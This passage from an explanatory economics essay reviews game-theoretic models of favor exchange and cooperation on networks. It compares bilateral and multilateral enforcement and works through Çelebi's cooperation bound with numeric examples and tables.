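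Cliques in a quilt can't have more than m + 1 members, because in a larger one a player could refuse one partner, make peace with the rest and lose fewer than m links. This limit leads to the odd prediction that a less patient group can have more links. With m = 2, a quilt of ten people can contain at most four triangles, which gives 12 links and leaves one person out. At δ = 0.9, where m is 4, they can form two cliques of five, with 20 links.

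### Punishments that nobody wants to cancel

By contrast, Ali, Miller and Yang (2017) find in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* that when everyone sees everything, renegotiation does not reduce cooperation at all and no particular network shape is necessary. As punishment, a cheat works at her next meeting while her partner, whoever that is, does nothing, and then everyone returns to normal.

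This works in the triangle, where the maximum effort with public information is 20. Alice loses 20² = 400 by doing penance at that level, and her future with both partners afterward is worth 2 × 10 × 20 = 400. Her total payoff is therefore zero, the same as if everyone had shunned her forever. The partner who receives the penance gets 420 from that meeting instead of the usual 20 and has no wish to let her off. Everyone else goes on as usual.

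Ali and colleagues trace the disagreement with Jackson and colleagues to two assumptions. In Jackson and colleagues' model, the link between a cheat and the victim is cut automatically, and players can renegotiate only the other punishments. The size of a favor is also fixed, so players cannot adjust how much they do for each other. In Ali and colleagues' model, players can renegotiate every punishment and adjust how much effort they make.

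The automatic cut appears to matter more, because penance also works with fixed favors. Suppose all ten players in the favor example are linked, and nobody helps a player who has refused a favor until that player has done a favor for somebody. At δ = 0.9, the future is worth 2.59 to a player in good standing and about 0.63 to a player who owes a favor, so a player who refuses gains 1 today and loses 1.97 in the future. A player who owes a favor is willing to do it, because doing so gives up 1 and restores the 1.97. The others don't have to help that player until then and can still ask for favors, so they have no reason to cancel the punishment. Penance works whenever δ is at least 0.776, the same threshold as if all nine partners left forever. With m = 4, a quilt could contain only 20 of the 45 links that penance sustains.

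Penance is harder to organize when people see only their own dealings, because Alice's next partner may not know that she owes any. Partners can also make secret deals. Ali and colleagues therefore start from contagion and allow any two people to reconcile once both know that something went wrong. Each person who has seen cheating shirks on each partner once. Afterward, the partner who shirked first does penance to the other. If both shirked at the same meeting, they resume cooperation at the level two people can sustain on their own.

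The table applies their condition to groups in which everyone is linked, with the same meeting and discount rates as before.

| People in the group | Maximum effort, bilateral | Contagion with secret deals | Contagion without deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10.4 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 23.0 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 191 |

In the triangle, secret deals eliminate most of what contagion adds. In a group of 100, the loss is about 5 percent, and Ali and colleagues prove that the proportional loss approaches zero as the group grows. In a large group, most of Alice's partners will have heard of the trouble before she reaches them, so she can make peace with them. But peace restores only an effort of 10, compared with the 182 she gave up. Other equilibria may withstand secret deals better than this one, but Ali and colleagues show that none does as well as contagion without deals.

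Fudenberg and Wolitzky apply a related test to strangers who meet at random and sometimes make mistakes. The test requires that two people who meet never choose one self-enforcing outcome when another would leave both better off, given what they expect to happen afterward. A version of contagion that tolerates some mistakes does best among the schemes that pass. However, its benefits shrink faster than those of a fixed partnership as mistakes become more common or cheating more tempting, so it is best suited to low-stakes dealings.

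Secret deals can also weaken a trade embargo. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) considered a medieval merchant guild that embargoes a city whose ruler has failed to protect its members. If each merchant can quietly resume trade at the level that the merchant and the city could sustain alone, the embargo loses much of its force. Ali and colleagues examine a similar case, in which a single party such as an employer deals with many others who can talk among themselves. They find that secret deals do no harm there, even though outsiders see none of the dealings. Only the employer has to be deterred by the threat of losing many partners, so a worker who makes a secret deal after the employer has cheated can do so on terms that punish the employer as severely as possible.

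## Why did the earlier literature concentrate on multilateral punishment?

Most of the theory of cooperation on networks is about ostracism, contagion, quilts and penance, while bilateral enforcement comes down to one inequality about a single pair. Çelebi thinks this imbalance arose partly because the inequality unrealistically predicts either no cooperation or universal cooperation. This claim about earlier researchers appears in the 2024 version of Çelebi's paper, while the introduction to the 2023 draft contains only the prediction. If the claim is right, much of the field studied third parties because of a modeling shortcut, the assumption that partners are irreplaceable, whether or not third parties do much of the punishing in real life.

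### The argument in steps

Çelebi's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Earlier models of cooperation on networks fix how often each link is active.
2. A fixed rate amounts to assuming monopolistic favors, since nobody can fill the gap that a lost partner leaves.
3. With monopolistic favors, bilateral enforcement supports either no links or all of them.
4. Real societies show neither.
5. Researchers therefore turned to multilateral enforcement.

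Çelebi argues for the first four steps and says they help explain the fifth, but does not quote any earlier author who reasoned this way.

Step 4 is easy to accept, because people knew without data that the residents of a town do not all exchange favors with each other. In the Indian villages, few people have more than four partners. Çelebi also mentions people in the Soviet Union, most of whom relied on a small set of others for scarce goods, and firms that build long-term relationships with only some of their suppliers.

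Step 3 is weaker than it looks. Of the three models with fixed rates that Çelebi names, only Jackson and colleagues' model, which has identical players, produces the jump from nothing to everything. Lippert and Spagnolo let pairs differ, and Ali and Miller let partners adjust the stakes. Either feature allows outcomes between none and all.

The dates are also a problem for step 5. Bendor and Mookherjee compared the two kinds of enforcement in 1990, and Kandori's and Ellison's papers followed in 1992 and 1994. The three network models date from 2004 to 2013, so the interest in third parties predates them by at least a decade. Çelebi's equivalence extends to models that draw pairs at random, as Kandori's and Ellison's do, so the same reasoning could in principle have influenced them too, but they gave other reasons.

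### What the earlier authors wanted to know

Kandori wanted to extend the folk theorem, which already worked for two people who keep meeting, to people who change partners over time. Under this theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. In a passage of the introduction that yyasuda (2005) quotes on an economics blog, Kandori points out that "many important transactions are infrequent in nature." Economies grow through specialization, and people can gain more by dealing with many different specialists than with a few fixed partners, but they then seldom meet the same specialist twice.

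The monopolistic formula shows how severe this problem is. Suppose each player in a group has one specialty and, as in the ten-player example, a favor is worth 5 and costs 1. As the group grows, each player needs help just as often but spreads the requests over more specialists.

| People, each with one specialty | Lowest δ if only the victim punishes | Lowest δ if everyone sees and punishes every refusal |
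|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.969 | 0.776 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.759 |
| 900 | 0.9996 | 0.758 |

The last column assumes that everyone is linked to everyone else and that requests reach each person one at a time. With 100 specialists, a favor would have to be worth 41 instead of 5 to bring the bilateral threshold back down to 0.969. Under multilateral punishment, group size hardly matters, because a player's partners together need that player about as often in a large group as in a small one.

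Kandori was thus concerned that bilateral punishment fails when any two people rarely meet, which is one half of the all-or-nothing result. The other half, universal cooperation above the threshold, was unlikely to trouble Kandori, who set out to show that a whole community can cooperate. According to Nava, most work on random matching likewise seeks folk theorems and seldom examines which punishment works best.

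In Ellison's model, players cannot recognize their opponents, so bilateral enforcement is impossible however patient they are. This anonymity is enough to explain why Ellison studied contagion.

Other researchers started from history. From roughly the 11th to the 14th century, long-distance trade blossomed in Europe although political units were small and fragmented (Masten and Prufer 2014). Scholars turned to private institutions to explain how merchants governed their affairs without a state to enforce contracts. Milgrom, North and Weingast's 1990 paper on the judges at the trade fairs belongs to this work. According to yyasuda, Kandori credited it as one of two papers that began extending the folk theorem to changing partners. The history did not by itself favor multilateral punishment, since the Genoese merchants relied on bilateral punishment and courts. But a merchant who trades often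 and seldom twice with the same person has little to lose with any one partner and a great deal to lose if every trader hears of a fraud.

Sociology was another starting point. Çelebi and Wolitzky both acknowledge Mark Granovetter and James Coleman as early influences. Granovetter argued in 1985 that economic dealings are embedded in wider social relationships, and Coleman argued that people can enforce norms more easily when their contacts also know each other. Both arguments already involve third parties. Wolitzky's survey opens with three cases (school and well committees in Kenya, informal loans in Peru and sales on eBay), and in all three, people other than the victim impose the penalty.

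Çelebi's account fits Jackson and colleagues best. Their abstract describes societies in which any two people interact "too infrequently to sustain exchange," but the possible loss of several relationships can sustain it. They therefore assume that these societies are below the bilateral threshold, where Çelebi's Proposition 1 leaves only the empty network. But they set bilateral enforcement aside because meetings are rare, and do not argue that it would link too many people if it worked.

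None of these papers gives the all-or-nothing pattern as a motive. They describe settings where bilateral punishment is too weak or impossible, then examine whether a community can do better. Wolitzky likewise describes the network papers as studies of what multilateral punishment can achieve when players are too impatient for bilateral punishment to work.

### Why bilateral enforcement left network theorists little to study

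Jackson and colleagues, and Ali and Miller, wanted to know how the shape of a network affects cooperation. Under bilateral enforcement with constant link values, the shape has no effect, because the condition for one pair to cooperate does not depend on the other links in the network.

Under contagion, by contrast, six people in Ali and Miller's model can sustain more effort in two triangles than in a circle. A researcher comparing networks therefore finds differences only when punishment spreads from one link to another. Wolitzky similarly concludes from the irrelevance theorem that network structure can affect whether cooperation is possible only if at least one of the theorem's conditions fails.

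Researchers who worked on very patient players had a related reason not to study bilateral enforcement. Nava calls a game separable if each player can choose a different action toward each neighbor and the player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each relationship. Patient players can treat each relationship in such a game as its own two-person game, and the ordinary folk theorem applies to each. Nava's survey of folk theorems for networks omits separable games because the result would be trivial.

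This group was interested in games in which a player must treat all neighbors alike, or in which distant people affect each other. In these games the community has to find out who misbehaved, so the network matters again. Nava reports a result that Ben-Porath and Kahneman proved in 1996 for players who can publicly announce what they have seen. If at least two others observe each player, players who are patient enough can sustain nearly every outcome that is worthwhile for each of them. One observer is not enough for every game, because the community detects lies by comparing reports. If two observers' reports conflict, it knows that somebody lied and can punish them. Renault and Tomala found in 1998 that if players do not discount the future and cannot talk, the network must stay connected when any one player is removed, so that no single player can block the flow of information.

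This explanation shares Çelebi's main premise that link values do not vary with the network. The two differ on why researchers would have disliked bilateral enforcement. On Çelebi's account, nobody would have believed its prediction. On the alternative account, two-person theory had already solved it, and it predicted nothing about the shape of networks beyond the number of links a pair of thresholds allows. Çelebi describes earlier researchers as using networks mainly as channels for reporting cheating and as paths along which contagion spreads. Bilateral enforcement requires neither, which supports the alternative.

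Later authors could also study punishment by neighbors with methods that Kandori and Ellison had developed for punishment by strangers. Wolitzky's 2013 model generalizes their setting to networks, with random matching as a special case. That model and Ali and Miller's both rely on Ellison's way of making victims willing to spread defection.

### Does multilateral punishment avoid the jump?

Turning to multilateral punishment would not have let researchers escape the choice between none and all. The reasoning that follows is an inference from the formulas, not a theorem from any of the papers.

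Assume as before that all pairs are alike, links are free, everybody sees every refusal, and requests come one at a time. If the harshest punishment follows each refusal, a player weighs the cost of one favor against the loss of every link. Suppose that some network with at least one link can last. Each linked player in it then has enough to lose to keep helping, with at most N − 1 links, where N is the number of players. In the complete network everybody has N − 1 links, so a refusal saves the same cost and loses at least as much. Everybody therefore helps there too, and the complete network can last whenever any non-empty network can.

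In the ten-player example, multilateral punishment lowers the threshold for cooperation from δ = 0.969 to 0.776, but cooperation still jumps from nobody to all ten players at the threshold. With 900 people, the model predicts that everyone could exchange favors with everyone else at a discount factor of 0.758, where bilateral punishment would support no cooperation. If the aim had been to explain why people have only a few partners, multilateral punishment would have been a worse explanation than bilateral punishment.

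If requests from all partners arrive simultaneously, the irrelevance theorem applies, so the threshold returns to the bilateral one and the pattern is again none or all.

Between the two thresholds, the network people would form depends on who is already linked. At δ = 0.9, a player in the ten-player example needs four partners to have a reason to help. If the players start in two separate groups of five, each already has enough partners to be trustworthy. Two people from different groups would then gain by linking, since each new link is worth 0.032 per period, and such links would keep forming until all ten were linked. But nobody acting alone would start a relationship with a person who has no partners, because one new link would not give that person enough to lose.

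Çelebi's test of strong stability rules out any network in which two people could add a link that benefits them and can last. At δ = 0.9, this therefore leaves only the empty network or a single group of five to ten people who are all linked to each other, with everybody else left out. Groups smaller than ten persist only because an outsider would have to win over four members at once. Those members would gain from letting the outsider in, so if they could agree to act together, the group would grow to include everybody. Neither the empty network nor a single group resembles the villages, where most people have a partner and hardly anyone has many.

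The sparse networks in multilateral models come from assumptions other than multilateral enforcement. In Ali and Miller's main theorem, separate cliques of d + 1 people do best because nobody may have more than d partners. Without that limit, people would want larger cliques, which sustain more effort. Under bilateral enforcement, a cap would give the same number of links, and so would rising costs of forming links, which led ten people to stop at five partners each in the earlier example.

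Wolitzky's 2013 model takes the network as given. Its levels of cooperation vary smoothly because players choose how much to contribute, as they do in Ali and Miller's bilateral benchmark. Adding a link never slows the spread of news about cheating, so it never lowers the levels of cooperation that the model's formula gives. Here, too, the complete network supports the most cooperation. Masson and colleagues obtain partial cooperation from a cost threshold, which a pair acting alone could also adopt.

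Jackson and colleagues make the strongest case that multilateral enforcement itself leads to sparse networks. Their two requirements, on renegotiation and on the spread of a quarrel, concern punishment by third parties and would have no role if only the victim reacted. Together they imply social quilts, which are sparse. Joining another clique of m + 1 members to a quilt adds at most m people, where m is, as before, the number of links that a player must stand to lose, so a quilt of n people has at most (n − 1)/m cliques. Each clique contains m(m + 1)/2 links, so the average person has fewer than m + 1 partners.

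For a village of 900 with m = 2, that means at most 449 triangles and an average of just under three partners. These numbers are close to what surveys find. But without the limit on contagion, many other networks can last, and penance can sustain even the complete network. The small number of partners in a quilt therefore depends on the restrictions that Jackson and colleagues place on multilateral punishment.

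### Researchers who studied bilateral enforcement anyway

Not all of the earlier literature concentrated on third parties. In *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, Ghosh and Ray (2023) recall that by the summer of 1993 there was already a literature on repeated games between fixed players, which economists had applied to product quality, government debt and informal insurance. They also recall a cluster of papers on community enforcement, some still circulating as drafts, including those by Bendor and Mookherjee and by Kandori.

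Ghosh and Ray thought both lines of work had neglected people who choose whether to stay with a partner and who can learn about others only by dealing with them. Suppose Alice can cheat Bob, leave, and find a new partner who has never heard of her. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperation gives her 1 per period and cheating gives her 2 once. If every new relationship starts with full cooperation, she does best by cheating a new partner every period.

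The remedy is to make new relationships start slowly. In a simplified version with δ = 0.8, suppose new partners do nothing for each other for two periods and then cooperate fully. A partner who stays in an established relationship gets a total of 5. A partner who cheats gets 2 today and then a new relationship worth 0.8³ × 5 = 2.56, for a total of 4.56. Staying is therefore better than cheating, even though nobody outside the relationship ever learns of the cheating. With only one period of waiting, the total from cheating would be 5.2 and cooperation would fail.

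Any two new partners would rather skip the delay of starting small. Ghosh and Ray solve this problem by supposing that some people are habitual cheats. Each pair then benefits from starting small, because it reveals a cheat before much is at stake. Ghosh and Ray criticize the earlier literature for assuming too much information and too little freedom to leave. They say nothing in that criticism about bilateral punishment yielding all or nothing.

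Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, had also studied personal exchange that the partners enforce themselves. In Kranton's model, people can obtain goods from regular partners or in a market. As more people deal with regular partners, finding goods in the market becomes harder, so losing a partner hurts more and reciprocity becomes easier to enforce. Conversely, a large market can destroy personal exchange that would have been more efficient. The value of a bilateral relationship therefore depends on what everyone else does, which the models with constant link values rule out.

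Economists who study relational contracts, the informal agreements that sustain long-term dealings between firms or between employers and workers, have always relied on bilateral incentives, often with some support from courts. Wolitzky lists examples from 1987, 1989 and 2003. Whether everybody cooperates with everybody is not a question when there is only one employer and one worker. When this literature did consider several partners, it found partial cooperation. In a 2011 model by Board, which Çelebi cites as a precursor, a firm divides its possible suppliers into insiders, whom it keeps dealing with, and outsiders.

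Bendor and Mookherjee compared the two kinds of enforcement directly and found that third parties can add nothing to what each victim does alone. If anything, this was a reason to study bilateral enforcement more closely. Bloch, Dutta and Manea did so in 2019 with the same kind of favor exchange that Çelebi studies. In their model, people ask others for favors until somebody helps, and the two then become exclusive partners and leave the network. Çelebi instead lets people keep as many partners as they like and asks when they would stop wanting another.

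## What changes when one partner can stand in for another?

People stop wanting more partners when the ones they have can do most of what they need. If Bob is busy, Carol may be free to give a lift or babysit for an hour, but only Bob can repair a boiler.

Çelebi calls favors substitutable when every player can provide every favor with the same probability p in any period. If several of Alice's partners can help her, a randomly chosen one does.

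### How often a partner makes a difference

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are all linked, and each can provide a given favor with probability p = 0.8. As an earlier draft by Çelebi explains, Bob helps Alice if he alone is able, which has probability p(1 − p) = 0.16, or if Carol is able too and chance picks him, which has probability p²/2 = 0.32. Bob therefore does 48 percent of the favors Alice needs. Yet losing him would lower her chance of getting help only from 96 to 80 percent, because Carol could have done two-thirds of the favors he does.

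With monopolistic favors, how often Bob helps Alice also measures how much she needs him. With substitutable favors, she needs him only when he is pivotal, that is, when he can help and none of her other partners can. If she has d partners, each able to help with probability p, this happens in a fraction p(1 − p)^(d−1) of the cases in which she needs something. At p = 0.2, Bob is pivotal in 20 percent of cases if he is her only partner, about 8 percent if she has five partners, and less than 3 percent if she has ten.

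If everybody does every favor, a player with d partners earns on average, per period,

αv · [1 − (1 − p)^d] − Σⱼ αc · [1 − (1 − p)^(dⱼ)]/dⱼ

where α is, as before, the probability that a player needs a favor, and the sum runs over the player's partners j, each of whom has dⱼ partners. The first term is the value of the help the player gets. In the second, each partner j gets help with probability α[1 − (1 − p)^(dⱼ)], and the player does 1/dⱼ of it.

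The second term makes well-connected people good partners. At p = 0.2, someone whose only partner is Alice brings her 20 percent of their needs, someone with four partners brings her about 15 percent, and someone with ten brings her about 9 percent. Neighbors with few partners are therefore more of a burden, which matters a great deal when people choose whom to link with.

### The cooperation bound

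Under bilateral punishment, Alice still compares what she saves by refusing Bob today, c − γ, with the present value of what she loses if he leaves, but that value now depends on the network. Çelebi proves that a network is stable exactly when neither partner in any link would gain by refusing the other, with each link considered separately. If Alice gains nothing by cheating any one partner, she gains nothing by cheating several, because losing Bob would make Carol pivotal more often and give Alice more reason to keep her.

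To find the most links anybody can keep, take the most favorable case, a player with n partners who have n partners each. Losing one partner costs this player αvp(1 − p)^(n−1) per period in lost help and saves αc[1 − (1 − p)^n]/n in favors no longer owed. Multiplying the difference by δ/(1 − δ), setting it against c − γ, and then multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

δαvp(1 − p)^(n−1) − δαc[1 − (1 − p)^n]/n ≥ (1 − δ)(c − γ)

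The cooperation bound, B*, is the largest n for which this holds. In Çelebi's illustration, a favor is worth 5.3 and costs 1.5, and refusing one brings a legal penalty γ of 1. Each player needs a favor a tenth of the time, each partner can help a fifth of the time, and δ is 0.95. The right side is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

| Partners each player has (n) | Future help from one partner | Future favors owed to that partner | Left side | Lowest δ at which n partners can last |
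|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.868 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.920 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.940 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.956 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 11 | 0.011 | 0.012 | −0.001 | none |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.006 | none |

The left side is about 0.031 with four partners and 0.022 with five, so B* is 4. A network cannot last if anyone in it has more than four partners. The person with the most partners would have at least five, and none of those partners would have more than that person does. Each would therefore ask at least as much as the formula assumes, and the person would refuse the next request.

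In this example, the left side turns negative at eleven partners, is lowest at about twenty, and then rises toward zero from below, so Çelebi's description of it as strictly decreasing toward zero is not quite right. The bound still holds because the ratio of help received to favors owed falls with every added partner. The left side therefore decreases while it is positive and stays negative after that, so it crosses 0.025 only once.

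In the last column, the all-or-nothing pattern disappears. As players become more patient, they can keep one partner, then two, then three, even though all players are alike, links are free and favors come in one size. In earlier sections, intermediate outcomes arose only when one of those assumptions was dropped.

Greater patience cannot sustain more than ten partners per player. With eleven, each player would rather drop a partner even when nobody is asking for a favor. Dropping partners makes the group worse off, because a player in a network where everybody has n partners earns α(v − c)[1 − (1 − p)^n], which always rises with n. But when everybody has eleven partners, another of Bob's partners could have done about three out of four of the favors Alice does for him. Alice does all the work, while much of the benefit goes to those other partners, who are spared it. Greater patience weakens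 the temptation to refuse a favor, but it doesn't make players more willing to do other people's share.

B* rises with the value of a favor, with patience and with the legal penalty, and it falls with the cost. Çelebi's proposition on these effects leaves out p, the chance that a partner is able to help, which can raise or lower B*. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, B* is 0 at p = 0.05, 3 at p = 0.1, 4 at p = 0.2, 2 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0.8. It is low at both ends because a partner who can seldom help is not worth the trouble, while a single partner who can nearly always help is enough.

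With substitutable favors, each player in the ten-player example from earlier sections, where p = 0.8, can sustain one partner once δ reaches 0.758 and two once it reaches 0.969, but never three. At δ = 0.970, where monopolistic favors allowed all 45 links, the players keep only ten. Those ten links deliver 0.96 favors per period, compared with 0.72 from the 45, because a player who needs help can get it from either of two people instead of one particular specialist.

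Group size also matters less when favors are substitutable, because B* does not depend on the number of players. A town of 10,000 can sustain as many partners per person as a group of ten. With monopolistic favors, adding an eleventh specialist to the ten-player example at δ = 0.970 would end all cooperation.

Çelebi extends the bound on the number of partners to groups in which people can supply some types of favor and not others, provided that anyone who can supply a type does so with at least some minimum probability. There has to be a limit because, in any period, at most one of Alice's partners can be the only one able to help her. The probabilities that each partner is pivotal therefore add up to at most 1, and the help she would miss, counted partner by partner, adds up to at most αv per period. She would refuse to help any partner who accounted for less than (1 − δ)(c − γ)/δ of that,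 so she can have no more than δαv/[(1 − δ)(c − γ)] partners, which is 20 in the example. The true bound is much lower because this calculation ignores the favors she owes.

### Who gets left with few partners

Many networks below the bound are also stable, including the empty one. To find out which would form, Çelebi again uses strong stability, under which no two players can form a link that benefits them and lasts. Suppose two unlinked players have k partners each, with k less than B*. If they link, both have k + 1, both gain, and the link holds. In a strongly stable network, then, all players with exactly k partners must already be linked to each other, and since each has only k links there can be at most k + 1 of them. This is Theorem 2. It also covers the best case, since any network in which everyone has exactly B* partners is strongly stable. (The numbers must allow it, as nine people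 cannot each have exactly three partners.)

At most B*(B* + 1)/2 people can have fewer than B* partners, however large the population. With a bound of 4, that is 10 people, so in a village of 900 at least 890 would have exactly four partners. The Indian villages fit the ceiling of four partners but not the uniformity, because some people there have no partner and the theorem allows only one such person. The agreement on the ceiling is weak evidence, because the parameter values behind the bound of 4 are illustrations, not estimates.

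The stragglers can be much worse off than everybody else. In an example by Çelebi, a favor is worth 7 and costs 1, there is no legal penalty, and δ is 0.99. Each player needs a favor with probability 0.15, and each partner can help with probability 0.25, which gives a bound of 9. If 22 identical players form fully linked, separate groups of ten, eight and four, they have nine, seven and three partners each and earn about 0.83, 0.78 and 0.52 per period, respectively.

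One would expect somebody from the group of eight to link with somebody from the group of four, since both have room for more partners. To test this, let m be the number of partners a player has before the new link and n the number the new partner has. The link's future value to the first player, minus the cost of one favor, is

h(m, n) = −c + [δ/(1 − δ)] · α · {vp(1 − p)^m − c[1 − (1 − p)^(n+1)]/(n + 1)}

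For the player from the larger group, h(7, 3) is about −0.07. The link is worth 0.93, slightly less than the cost of one favor. This player would benefit if the link lasted, but would refuse the new partner's first request, so it can't last. (The paper prints h(8, 4), which is also negative, but the function takes the numbers of partners before linking.) The link would be worth 9.3 to the player from the small group, but part of the problem is that someone with so few partners would ask for help too often.

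The people who most need new partners are thus the least attractive as partners. This is because they started out in a small group, not because of their abilities or character. Their shortage of partners makes others unwilling to honor a link with them.

### Paying for favors

A very small payment can fix this. If the player with few partners paid 0.03 for each favor received, which costs 1 to provide, the link would be worth slightly more than 1 to the other player and would hold. Çelebi shows that when players can pay each other, everyone able to pay reaches the bound, as long as there are at least B* such people.

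Payments do not raise the bound B*. If two players both have more than B* partners, their link is worth too little to both of them, and a payment only moves value from one to the other. B* is therefore a plausible limit for firms as well as neighbors, at least where suppliers are interchangeable. But firms may keep few long-term partners for other reasons, such as the expense of building a relationship.

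When some players are richer than others, players partner only with those of similar wealth. Suppose δ = 0.95, α = 0.1, p = 0.1, v = 9, and there is no legal penalty. If a favor costs everybody 1.3, the bound on partners is 2. If some players become rich, so that a favor costs them only 1, and only they can make payments, their bound rises to 4. In every strongly stable network, the rich then have exactly four partners, all rich, while the poor have at most two, all poor. A rich player prefers a rich partner to a poor one because a rich partner has more people to turn to and so asks less of each.

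The income gap between rich and poor players is much larger than their difference in costs alone would produce. A poor player with two partners earns 0.146 per period, and a rich player with four earns 0.275. If the rich player also had only two partners, the lower cost of favors would raise earnings by just 0.006. Çelebi divides the gap into the effects of lower cost, a larger network and better-connected partners, and in this example the network accounts for almost all of it. With monopolistic favors, additional partners would not decline in value and well-connected partners would offer no advantage, so the two groups would have no reason to separate.

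### When being asked is the reward

Suppliers benefit from requests, which are a burden in the favor game, and this reverses part of the logic. In *Networked Markets and Relational Contracts*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2017) study a market in which each buyer needs one delivery per period and each supplier is available only some of the time. The chosen supplier can cheat by keeping the deal's full value, but the buyer then stops ordering from it. Buyers would like many suppliers, so that one is always available. But each supplier stays honest only if it expects enough future orders, and a buyer has only one order per period.

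A simplified version shows how this limits the number of suppliers. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 and its price is 5, so a supplier gains 5 by cheating. Each supplier is available with probability 0.2, and the buyer chooses at random among the available regular suppliers. With k regulars, each gets an order with probability [1 − 0.8^k]/k per period, the same expression that gave the chance of being asked for a favor. At δ = 0.9, a regular's future orders are worth 9 × 5 times this probability, and they must be worth at least 5 to deter cheating. The probability is high enough with seven regulars (0.113) but not with eight (0.104).

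Someone who does favors therefore benefits when the recipient has many others to ask, whereas a supplier benefits when its customer has few others to buy from.

Elliott and colleagues also allow for deliveries that fail through no fault of the supplier. The buyer can't tell bad luck from cheating, so it must drop a supplier after any failure to deter cheating. If 15 percent of deliveries fail in this way and the buyer replaces lost suppliers immediately, the maximum number of regular suppliers it can keep falls from seven to three, because each relationship is likely to end sooner and is worth less. In the full model, replacement takes time, because a buyer meets only one new supplier per period and must give existing ones priority. A brief run of failures can therefore leave buyers short of suppliers long after conditions have returned to normal.

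These numbers come from a model in which the buyer treats all regulars alike. Elliott and colleagues impose this and several other restrictions because the best possible arrangement would be too complicated for people to understand and check. They cite Andrews and Barron's result that a firm may do better by favoring suppliers it has traded with recently, which rewards a supplier most when it could cheat. A buyer who did this might keep more suppliers honest.

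The distinction between regulars and everyone else goes back to *Relational Contracts and the Value of Loyalty* (Board, 2011), where a single buyer chooses repeatedly among several possible suppliers. Since any supplier could exploit the buyer once chosen, the buyer has to let each one earn enough profit to make honesty worthwhile. That profit acts as a fixed cost of starting a relationship. If a new supplier needs to expect profits worth 5 in total, the buyer will not switch to save 1 on today's order. The buyer therefore trades efficiently with a set of insiders and is biased against outsiders, even when an outsider would be cheaper that day. The set of partners in the favor game is also bounded, but there the reason is that one more partner would seldom be needed.

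### Sellers who can afford to lose a customer

The model closest to the favor model is the market with many buyers and sellers in *Community Structure and Market Outcomes* (Fainmesser 2012). Each seller can produce at most one unit per period, and each buyer wants one. Linked buyers and sellers meet in random order, and a seller can cheat by passing off low quality as high. Only the cheated buyer learns of it and reacts, by refusing to buy from the seller.

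A seller that cheats a buyer loses the profit on a sale multiplied by the chance that it could have sold only to that buyer, which is the chance that the buyer is pivotal. Suppose a seller has one unit to sell each period and two buyers, neither of whom knows any other seller. If it cheats one, it can always sell to the other, so it loses nothing and neither buyer can trust it. If each buyer also has one alternative seller, who serves nobody else, the first seller sells 75 percent of the time with both buyers and 50 percent with only one. A little competition therefore makes the seller more trustworthy, because losing either buyer would reduce its sales by an average of a quarter of a unit per period.

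This stops working when a seller has too many customers. If every buyer has one alternative seller of this kind, a seller with d buyers who cheats one of them lowers its chance of a sale by (1/2)^d in each later period. If the price is 3 and good quality costs 1, an honest sale earns 2 and cheating saves 1. At δ = 0.75, buyers who never forgive can then trust a seller with two customers but not one with three.

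Fainmesser finds that links are most valuable, and cooperation easiest, when buyers and sellers have similar numbers of links, when those numbers are small, and when sellers who share one buyer share most of their others. The last condition has no counterpart in the favor model, where only the number of links matters. In a closed group of two sellers and two buyers, with each seller linked to both buyers, each link is worth a third of a sale. In a very long ring, where everybody also has two links, each link is worth about 0.23 of a sale. Links are worth more in the closed group because a rival who has just sold to one buyer has nothing left for the other, so the second buyer tends to be free when the first is not, and the seller needs both.

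The shape of a network can thus affect even bilateral enforcement. Small closed groups do well here, although no news of cheating spreads, because of who is free to trade with whom. Under contagion, they did well because such news spreads quickly inside them.

Sparse markets can reduce trade, however, because trade is greatest when every buyer can deal with every seller. If ten sellers and ten buyers are all linked, every seller always sells, but a seller who loses one buyer misses only about one sale in 55 periods, which is hardly a threat. Splitting them into five closed groups of two sellers and two buyers loses no trade if every seller can always deliver, but it may if supply is unreliable. Suppose each buyer has two sellers, each able to deliver good quality half the time. The buyer gets what it wants in 75 percent of periods. If ten such buyers pooled their twenty sellers, each would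 get it about 91 percent of the time, but no seller would need any particular buyer very much. Fainmesser concludes that the need to keep sellers honest rules out the networks with the most trade, and that this conflict is especially robust when supply fluctuates.

If buyers never talk to each other, some trade is still lost to the fear of cheating even as the market grows. Fainmesser and Goldberg (2011), in *Bilateral and Community Enforcement in a Networked Market with Simple Strategies*, add word of mouth to the same kind of market, so that a seller who cheats one buyer also loses the buyers who hear of it. When enough buyers share what they know, the fraction of trade lost goes to zero as the market grows.

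## Can bilateral and multilateral enforcement work side by side?

In Fainmesser and Goldberg's market, word of mouth adds to what each buyer can enforce alone. Çelebi finds that the two kinds of enforcement interfere with each other in the favor game. When partners can replace one another, a player with many partners in a close-knit community has little reason to keep a promise to anyone outside it.

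### How a community crowds out outside ties

Çelebi divides the players into communities. Members know how all their fellow members have treated each other, so they can punish a cheat together. Dealings between people from different communities stay private, so only the victim can react.

In the previous section's example, the cooperation bound B* is 4, a favor costs 1.5, refusing one brings a fine of 1, and each partner can help a fifth of the time. Alice exchanges favors with the nine other members of her community. Refusing one of them would save her only 0.5 after the fine, but she would lose the future cooperation of all nine, which is worth about 6.25 to her, so she helps.

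Olaf lives outside the community, has nine partners of his own, and offers to exchange favors with Alice. She can already find help 87 percent of the time, and Olaf would raise that to 89 percent. His help would add 0.0142 per period to her payoff, while doing favors for him would subtract 0.0134. The future of the link is worth about 0.016 to her, far less than the 0.5 she would save by refusing his first request. Her other partners would never hear of it, so she would refuse. If Olaf had only five partners, he would ask for help more often, and the link would lower her expected payoff even before he asked.

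Çelebi's Proposition 8 generalizes this. If a player has more than B* partners, all of them must belong to the player's own community. Otherwise, a link would join two players from different communities, at least one of whom has more than B* partners, and whichever of the two has more partners would gain by refusing the other.

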